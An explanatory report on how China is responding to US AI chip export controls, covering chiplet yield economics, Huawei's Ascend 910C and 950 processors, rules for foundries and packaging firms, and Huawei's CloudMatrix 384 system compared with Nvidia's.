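# Chiplets and efficient AI models as Chinese responses to US chip export controls

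## What the export controls restrict and how China can compensate

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions cover the most capable AI chips, the machines that make them, and the fast memory that sits beside the chips. The US Commerce Department writes the rules, and its Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they were meant to limit China's development of advanced weapons, military AI and high-tech surveillance.

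Chinese companies have responded to the controls in two ways. Hardware makers, above all Huawei, join several weaker pieces of silicon into one processor and link hundreds or thousands of processors into one system. AI developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba design models that need less computation for a given level of ability. How much of the lost computing power this replaces depends partly on factors such as the number of chips and their rated speeds, which outsiders can count or estimate, and partly on how well the hardware performs in daily use, about which companies publish much less.

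### Dies, packages and memory

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. To get more silicon into one processor, designers place several dies side by side on an interposer, a base with very dense copper wiring, and finish them as one package. Dies designed for this purpose are called chiplets. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, joins two large logic dies, which do the computing, with eight stacks of memory. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, but manufacturers normally advertise the package's speed.

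The memory in those stacks is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked dies that sit right beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of short wires. Ordinary memory sits farther away on a circuit board and has far fewer connections, so it delivers data much more slowly.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" once referred to a length on the chip, but now indicate how tightly a factory can pack transistors, the switches that do the computing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter with its best process in volume production, according to Epoch AI. The equivalent figure for Nvidia's newest chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, is about 224 million.

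SMIC's handicap comes from lithography, the step in which light prints the circuit. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print very fine features in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC must use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm, and print a single fine layer in several exposures. This works, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

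The Washington think tank CSIS finds in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the equipment controls have so far kept Chinese production from moving past the 7 nm node. It also mentions reports that former ASML engineers built an EUV machine in Shenzhen with parts from older ASML models. Such a laboratory machine would still be far from ready for production, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

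CSIS argues, though, that the controls have mainly pushed Chinese buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Domestic toolmakers' share of China's equipment market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. But CSIS thinks the gains were probably in equipment for older nodes, which adds little to the supply of AI processors for now.

### Training and running a model

A language model is a large set of learned numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Inference means running the finished model, and it continues for as long as people send requests.

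Inference begins with prefill, in which the model reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each parameter it fetches from memory serves many tokens, and arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Memory speed limits decode because the chip must fetch the parameters again for every new token, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens.

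A rough calculation shows how lopsided decode is. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, on a processor whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second. The processor can read the full set of parameters 40 times a second, so it cannot write more than 40 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 trillion operations a second in all. That is less than 1% of what Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, can perform. (Operators recover much of the idle arithmetic by serving many users in one batch, but each user brings a separate KV cache for the chip to read.)

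A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model reduces both the arithmetic and the reading of parameters. Its designers divide much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If the model above used only 10 billion of its 100 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters), it would need a tenth of the arithmetic and, for a single user, about a tenth of the reading. It would still need enough memory for all 100 billion, and if the experts were on different chips, data would have to move between those chips for every token. An MoE model therefore suits a developer who lacks computing power but can connect many chips with plenty of total memory.

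### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The controls cover exports from the United States and also foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The US can therefore restrict TSMC in Taiwan, but it cannot use these rules to stop SMIC from making chips in China with machines SMIC already owns.

- October 2022: The Bureau required licenses to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, and limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.
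- October 2023: The Bureau rewrote the test for which chips need a license and extended the controls to many more countries, to stop diversion.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) brought HBM and further chipmaking equipment under control.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) and packaging firms new duties to check whose chips they make.
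- April to August 2025: The US government began to require a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and then started granting licenses.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's stronger H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: A rule in force since November 19, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires licenses for chips bound for data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

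### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were fast at arithmetic and also fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China legally for several months in 2023. The Bureau concluded that chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. In October 2023 it dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

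TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. Only dense operations count. Data sheets often also print a "sparse" figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, compared with the threshold of 4,800. Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because it performs about twice as many operations. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

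TPP alone leaves an obvious way around the rule. A buyer could order several chips that each fall just under 4,800 and wire them together. The Bureau added performance density to prevent this. It is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimeters, and it leaves out dies from older processes with flat transistors, so padding a package with cheap silicon does not help. A data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19. Cut that die into quarters, and each quarter has a TPP of just under 4,000 but the same density of 19, so all four still need a license. (The odd-looking 5.92 is what a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would score on a die of 811 mm², close to the largest that a foundry can print.)

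Both measures cover arithmetic but not memory, so a chip can stay under the limits and still have fast memory, as Nvidia's H20 does. The 2023 rule also has a lower tier of control, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second on a die as large as the H100's. This gives it a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just outside the lower tier on both counts. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for decode.

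### Where H200 sales stand

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the product's American customers have received. Every shipment also goes through an independent US testing lab. Nvidia's later generations remain ineligible. Epoch AI lists the B300, a Blackwell chip, at 13.5 PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) in the 4-bit format FP4, which gives a TPP of 54,000.

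US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China has led to few deliveries. President Trump announced the policy change on December 8, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In late February, Bloomberg Law reported that Nvidia had still sold none (*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licenses that Beijing grants case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Most of each company's US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

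By November 6, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips had piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

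On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H20 and H200. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips in the previous quarter. US policy still allows sales of the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

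US export controls only partly explain the chip shortage that Huawei's processors have to fill. The US bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips to China, but the Chinese government itself kept out most of the H200s because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

### Counting computing power

Three quantities determine how much computing a company or a country can put to use:

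Useful computing power = number of chips × peak performance per chip × share of peak achieved

Analysts often combine the number of chips and their peak performance into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same performance on paper. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The share of peak performance that chips achieve in use is harder to learn. No chip runs at its peak for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In training, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak performance that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

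A model's ability depends on the useful computing power behind it and on how efficiently the model turns computation into ability. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would finish in just under nine days. Ten thousand chips with half the peak performance, running at 30% of their peak, would need more than 23 days. The developer could get back to nine days by using about 26,700 of the weaker chips, or by keeping the original 10,000 and designing a model that reaches the same ability with fewer than 19 billion active parameters.

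Chinese companies are trying to raise every one of these quantities.

| Response | What it aims to raise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Several dies in one package | Peak performance per chip; also the number of chips, because smaller dies have a better yield (the share that work) | Packaging failures, scarce HBM |
| Stacking logic dies in layers | Peak performance per chip | Not due in Huawei's AI chips until 2030 |
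| Chinese-made, stockpiled or smuggled memory | Number of chips | Factory capacity, export controls |
| Renting Nvidia chips abroad | Number of chips and peak performance per chip | The November 2026 rule |
| Large systems of linked chips | Share of peak achieved on large jobs | Network congestion, power use, breakdowns |
| Better software for Chinese chips | Share of peak achieved | Immature tools |
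| MoE models, smaller models, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Ability per unit of computation | Possible loss of ability |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 processors and has the same total peak performance as 384 separate processors. The network can let one large job use more of that performance, but how much more depends on the job and the software.

Unlike the hardware measures, more efficient ways to train or run a model can also help American companies. A chip package that Huawei designs adds only to China's computing power, whereas an efficiency method, once its inventors publish it, works just as well on American chips, and American companies have many more of them. Efficiency can therefore help a Chinese model reach a fixed level of ability without bringing it any closer to the best American one.

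## Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950, processors built from several dies

Huawei sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. Its main model of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two logic dies in one package, as does the Ascend 950, which followed in 2026. Chinese engineers were already arguing in 2022 about whether chiplets could make up for the chip factories China lacked.

### The chiplet policy

Che reported in *Tech war* that in 2022 some advocates of chiplets hoped several 14 nm dies, which China could make, would match a single 7 nm or even 3 nm chip if they were packaged with dies it could not make. Wayne Dai, chief executive of the chip design company VeriSilicon, suggested instead that China hoard chiplets that the US might later ban and assemble them into processors when needed. But Gao cites a Chinese industry expert who thought that chiplets, in the narrow sense of the word, did not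 suit the country's chip industry.

The skeptics had good reason to doubt that 14 nm dies could substitute for a 7 nm chip. Several 14 nm dies can hold as many transistors as one 7 nm die, but combining them doesn't make each transistor smaller or reduce its power use. Dai's point about a stockpile was closer to what happened. Huawei built many of its 910Cs from dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan and that US rules barred Huawei from buying.

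Government research funding was modest. The National Natural Science Foundation of China set aside up to $6.4 million for around 30 chiplet projects, according to Digital Watch's *China’s pursuit of tech self-sufficiency through chiplet tech initiative*. That is little more than $200,000 each. The foundation wanted work on reusable chiplet designs, packaging, and the software engineers use to design and simulate such processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Ramps Multi-Chiplet Efforts with Industry Heavyweights*. Semafor's *China invests in ‘Chiplet Valley’ to bypass US sanctions* reports that local officials were meanwhile courting chiplet companies for Wuxi, an eastern city promoting itself as a "Chiplet Valley".

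By then, at least 20 policy documents from local to central government had mentioned chiplets. Inquirer's *Chip wars* quotes Charles Shi, an analyst at the brokerage Needham, who called chiplets China's grand strategy for working around the limits on chipmaking equipment and thought it might even work.

A Chinese industry group published an interface standard for chiplets in December 2022, nine months after Intel, AMD, TSMC and others announced one called UCIe. These standards fix the signals that dies use to exchange data, so a buyer can combine dies from different companies. This matters most to small firms that want to buy some of their chiplets ready-made. Huawei has less need for a shared standard because it designs its own logic dies and can link them however it likes.

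### Why smaller dies yield more

Every wafer has defects, caused for example by dust or by a misaligned exposure, and SMIC's repeated exposures add to the risk. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins the die it hits, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The formula gives the chance that a die has no defects, and the product in the exponent is the average number of defects per die. If a wafer has 0.2 defects per square centimeter, an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has 1.6 defects on average, and about 20% of these dies work. A 400 mm² die has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% work.

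A standard wafer is 300 mm across. Ignoring the waste at its round edge, it has room for 88 of the large dies, of which about 18 would work, or 176 of the small ones, of which about 79 would work. Those 79 are enough for 39 two-die processors, each with as much silicon as one large die, so the manufacturer gets more than twice as many processors from the same wafer.

All of this gain comes from testing the dies before joining them. If a manufacturer joined untested dies, both would be good about 20% of the time (45% × 45%), the same as the yield of the single large die.

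How much a company gains also depends on how many defects its factory produces.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 800 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Gain in usable silicon from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 0.10 | 45% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 0.20 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 0.26 | 12% | 35% | 2.8 times |

SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the bottom row is based on Epoch AI's illustrative assumption that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. A factory with few defects gains only about 20% by splitting a large die, so this argument for chiplets is much stronger for SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

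The formula overstates the losses from defects in AI processors, because these consist of many identical cores and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one. Huawei sells the 950 with 36, 32 or 28 working cores, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who compiled the figures from Huawei's white paper. Some defects therefore disable only a few cores instead of ruining the entire die. This applies to large dies as well as small ones, so it somewhat reduces the advantage of splitting a processor into smaller dies.

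### What splitting costs

Circuits on the same die exchange data over very short wires. A signal to another die must pass through a driver circuit, cross the package and enter a receiver. That takes more time and more energy per bit, and the drivers and receivers take up die area that could otherwise be used for arithmetic.

The link between dies also has to be roughly as fast as the memory to avoid a bottleneck. If each of two dies has half of the memory attached to it, a program that ignores where its data is stored will fetch about half of that data from the other die's memory. Nvidia rates the link between the two dies of its Blackwell processors at 10 terabytes a second, while the memory of the B300, one of those processors, delivers 8.

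Packaging itself can fail. Suppose that a factory attaches each die or memory stack correctly 97% of the time. A package with six parts would then work 83% of the time, and one with twelve parts 69%. A failed package usually takes its good dies and its scarce memory with it. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work. At that rate, the 39 pairs of dies from the wafer above would give about 31 working processors. (A single large die has to survive packaging too, but with fewer parts to attach.)

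These drawbacks limit how many dies it makes sense to split a processor into. Cutting each 400 mm² die in half would raise the yield from 45% to 67%, a gain of 1.5 times, compared with 2.2 times for the first cut, and the designer would have to link four dies instead of two.

Splitting a processor into several dies also does not increase transistor density, where SMIC remains far behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process in volume production, and found that its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, closer than on Intel's advanced 18A process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the chip's transistor density was still 38% lower than Intel's.

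### The Ascend 910C

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, for a total of about 1,330 mm², 63% more than Nvidia's H100. Huawei rates its CloudMatrix 384 system, a cluster of 384 of these processors, at up to 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats, or about 780 TFLOPS per processor, compared with 989 for the H100. The H100 therefore performs about twice as much arithmetic per square millimeter, and Huawei made up most of the difference by using more silicon.

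A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Lockwood, however, names the Chinese company SMIC as the manufacturer of the 910C's dies.

The two accounts are compatible if Huawei used dies from both TSMC and SMIC. A teardown reveals the origin of the dies only in the processor examined, and Epoch AI says only that many of Huawei's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The reported use of TSMC dies makes sales of the 910C poor evidence of what SMIC can make. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, only about 26% of 665 mm² dies would work.

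### The Ascend 950

Huawei made the logic dies of the 950 much smaller, at about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks it probably did this to improve yield, because it now has to rely mainly on SMIC. At the same assumed defect density, the yield rises from 26% to 45%. Each processor also needs less silicon, so a wafer produces about 2.8 times as many pairs of good dies.

In 16-bit formats, the best version of the 950 reaches 547 TFLOPS, about 30% less than the 910C. It is faster with shorter numbers, reaching 1,034 TFLOPS in the 8-bit format FP8, which the 910C does not support natively, and 2,007 in the 4-bit format FP4. Multiplying shorter numbers takes smaller circuits, so the same silicon can do more operations, and each number takes less memory and less time to fetch. But shorter numbers are less precise, and developers have to keep this from degrading the model's answers.

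Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, which is true for 8-bit and 4-bit work. But the 910C scores higher on total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules, with about 12,500 compared with about 8,750 for the 950.

The package contains two logic dies and two I/O (input and output) dies, which handle traffic to and from the processor. Putting the I/O circuits on separate dies leaves more room on the logic dies for arithmetic. The two logic dies share 128 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, and the hardware keeps copies of the data consistent between them so that programs do not have to.

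Huawei also used some of the smaller dies' area to make the processor easier to program. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports the style of parallel programming that Nvidia's CUDA software relies on.

The Ascend 950 has two main variants, which use the same logic dies. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, when a model processes its prompt, and gave it 128 gigabytes of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's memory. Huawei calls the memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper LPDDR type, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes a second and suits decode, when the model generates its answer.

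Huawei announced 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 950PR, but its white paper lists lower figures, 1,784 TFLOPS for one version and 1,561 for another. The slower version went on sale in March 2026 on a plug-in card called the Atlas 350, which Huawei rates at 804 TFLOPS in FP8 and just under 600 watts. That is about 1.3 TFLOPS per watt, compared with about 2.8 for an H100 with a 700-watt limit.

### The comparison with Nvidia

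All the speeds below are for dense arithmetic.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT (best version) | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² | 1 of 814 mm² | 2 near the maximum size |
| 16-bit, TFLOPS | about 780 | 547 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| FP8, TFLOPS | not native | 1,034 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| FP4, TFLOPS | not native | 2,007 | not native | 13,500 |
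| Memory speed, TB/s | 3.2 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

The 950DT comes four years after the H100 began shipping. It has about the same logic area as the H100 and slightly faster memory, but about half the speed in FP8. It is almost seven times slower than the B300 in FP4. The B300's logic area is about twice as large, which accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of more than three comes from its denser transistors and from differences in design, clock speed and power.

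The comparison is less one-sided when price is included. Nobody has published an authoritative price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, the stage in which a model generates text, so the 950DT could be a reasonable purchase for a company that mainly needs text generation, provided that the software uses the chip well and the assumed price is about right.

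Chiplets alone do not give China an advantage, because Nvidia and AMD also use them. Nvidia's new Rubin processor moves its I/O circuits onto separate chiplets, as Huawei did with the 950. TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Each square millimeter Nvidia adds this way has about twice as many transistors as one from SMIC.

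Huawei nevertheless has to follow the same path, since SMIC's process will improve little before the end of the decade. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, is supposed to double the arithmetic speed of the 950, and Epoch AI expects it to use the same N+3 process. Most of the gain must then come from larger dies or from more of them. If the design stayed otherwise the same, the 960 would need about 1,600 mm² of logic, roughly what Nvidia already puts in a B300. The next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%, yet Huawei plans another doubling for the Ascend 970 in 2028. (LogicFolding, its plan to stack logic dies on top of each other, does not reach the Ascend line until 2030.)

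### Packaging plants and AMD's license

Huawei's plans therefore depend heavily on companies that can assemble large packages. China has 38% of the world market for assembling, testing and packaging chips, according to Semafor. Its largest packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have decades of experience, but mostly with simpler products than a processor with several large dies and stacked memory.

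Tongfu also has permanent rights to American technology. In 2016 AMD, which designs processors but no longer makes them, sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund for the chip industry supplied roughly three quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, because packaging then looked like routine work, as Wilcox explains in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026).

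The sale came with a license to the technology that AMD used in the plants. A Tongfu filing with China's securities regulator describes the license as worldwide, free, permanent and irrevocable. The plants may use the technology for any customer, and the license would remain in force even if AMD sold its remaining 15%. But Tongfu may not transfer the license or use it outside the two sites.

It is unclear whether any of this has helped Huawei. The same filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer of Tongfu. But Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using AMD's technology for other customers, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend processors. The license covers basic processes from 2016, which more advanced packaging builds on but which are not enough on their own to produce a modern AI processor. AMD itself used TSMC to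 package its MI300X, an AI processor made of many dies.

The US would now find it hard to cut Tongfu off without hurting AMD. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from its joint venture with Tongfu in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. Wilcox argues that no other supplier could take over that volume.

Chinese companies are spending far more on new plants than the state ever spent on chiplet research. Between May and July 2026, they announced nearly ten large packaging projects worth around 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion), according to Bork in *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage*. JCET is putting 7.8 billion yuan into a Shanghai plant for chiplet packaging and related work. Forehope plans to spend 10.3 billion yuan near Ningbo, and a subsidiary of Union Semiconductor plans to spend at least 7.5 billion yuan elsewhere in Shanghai.

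Little of this will help soon. The first phase of JCET's plant should open in the second half of 2028, and Forehope has spread its spending over eight years. Some of the money is for car electronics rather than AI. A Chinese securities report from March 2026, cited by Wilcox, called packaging the limit on the country's supply of computing power. Epoch AI gives more weight to the shortage of HBM. If it is right, a lack of memory could hold up new packaging lines.

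### How US rules treat dies and packages

A foundry cannot easily tell how the dies it makes will be used. Until 2025, its main warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order a die just below that count, have another company package it with a second die and HBM, and produce a processor that exceeded the US performance limits. Foundries could also be reluctant to inspect a customer's confidential design, and they cannot always tell from the design file how fast the finished chip will be.

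In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the burden of proof around. Foundries and packaging companies now have to presume that any logic die from a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a controlled data-center chip, and get a license to export it, unless one of these conditions holds:

- The US government has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to report on its orders.
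- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and vouches that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a US list of approved firms does the packaging and vouches for the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The transistor count covers every die in the package, so a customer can't avoid the limit by ordering small dies and joining them later. The foundry calculates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the density its process allows, without relying on the customer's description of the design. TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors in a square millimeter, so a single 300 mm² die counts as 27 billion transistors and is under the limit, while two in one package count as 54 billion and exceed it.

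The 910C shows why this method is stricter. Lockwood puts the whole processor at around 53 billion transistors. If that is right, each of its two logic dies has well under 50 billion and would not have triggered the old warning. Under the new method, a single 665 mm² die from TSMC's 7 nm process counts as having about 60 billion transistors on its own, twice the limit.

The Bureau's first list had 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. None of the packaging companies was Chinese, and the Penang plant cannot qualify either, since its ultimate parent is in China. But approval matters only for dies that a foundry has to export under these rules, so Tongfu can keep packaging other chips with AMD's technology.

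Shell companies outside China could still be used to get around the controls, because a foundry or an approved packager could clear an unknown designer's chip by attesting to its transistor count. The November 2026 rule largely closed this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an attestation no longer suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country already subject to the chip controls, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. In those cases the designer generally has to be approved or authorized. If it is neither, a controlled chip made for it needs a license regardless of the chip's destination.

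This also affects companies with no link to China. Holland & Knight gives the example of Israel, whose designers cannot count as authorized and so face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. In South Korea, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported fears that business would be lost by Samsung's foundry and by local packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from third countries quickly. Designers in Taiwan and the allied countries have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, after the Bureau postponed an earlier deadline in April (BIS, 2026). After that date, authorized status lasts only 180 days from application.

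The packaging rules make it much harder for Huawei to get more dies from TSMC, but they have little effect on the 950. SMIC makes most of the 950's logic dies in China, and Chinese companies can package them there for Chinese customers without a US license. The controls on chipmaking machines and HBM affect that processor more.

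## CloudMatrix 384 and Atlas 950, systems that link many weaker chips

Even with two dies in each package, Huawei's processors are several times slower than Nvidia's current ones, so Huawei connects more of them. AI data centers usually connect chips through two networks. The faster one joins a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, and the slower one connects these groups to each other.

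Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C processors in its scale-up domain, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell-generation rack. Huawei calls its large domains SuperPoDs and launched this one in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, describes CloudMatrix as the version that the company's cloud division rents out.

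Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Mint reports more than 370 customers. If every system has the full 384 processors, their combined peak performance would equal that of about 300,000 H100s, or half that of the Nvidia chips stuck in Hong Kong in November.

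### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its processors

Each server in CloudMatrix 384 holds eight 910Cs, four ordinary CPUs and seven switch chips. Four servers fill a rack, so twelve racks hold all 384 processors. Four more racks contain only switches.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the wiring. Each server has seven switch chips, and each chip has 16 links to 16 different switches in the central racks. Each central switch has 48 ports, one for every server in the system. A server can therefore send data to other servers as fast as its own processors can exchange it among themselves. The network is non-blocking, which means that all the processors can transmit at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and a message takes less than a microsecond longer.

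Huawei needs optical links to cover these distances. Copper cables are fast and reliable, but they can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per processor. They rate each one at 400 gigabits a second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 800. The lower rating fits the other figures better. Seven 400-gigabit links per processor add up to 2,800 gigabits (350 gigabytes) a second, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate of a processor's bandwidth. With a transceiver at both ends, those seven links account for 14 of the 18. (SemiAnalysis says that the system has no copper links at all, but Epoch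 AI describes copper within the racks.)

The processors communicate through UnifiedBus, Huawei's own protocol. In a conventional cluster, data sent between servers passes through several layers of network hardware and software. With UnifiedBus, a processor can directly read or write the memory of any other processor in the system. *UBEP* (2026), a paper on communication software for these systems, reports a bandwidth of nearly 400 gigabytes a second and delays of a few hundred nanoseconds.

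### The comparison with Nvidia's GB200 rack

SemiAnalysis estimated the figures below, and Tom's Hardware published them side by side. BF16 is a 16-bit number format.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Dense BF16 arithmetic, PFLOPS | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory, TB | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
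| Total scale-up bandwidth, TB/s | 65 | 134 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

The memory figures agree with *StrataCL* (2026), which lists 64 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second for each of the 910C's two dies. One GB200 processor performs about three times as much arithmetic as a 910C, but Huawei more than makes up for this by using over five times as many chips.

Comparing one Huawei system with one Nvidia rack overstates Huawei's advantage, however. A customer able to buy Nvidia's products could buy two racks and get 360 PFLOPS from 290 kW, but communication between the racks would be slower than within them. According to Epoch AI, each processor in a Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to processors elsewhere. CloudMatrix therefore has its clearest advantage in jobs that need fast links among more than 72 chips,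 or a very large shared memory.

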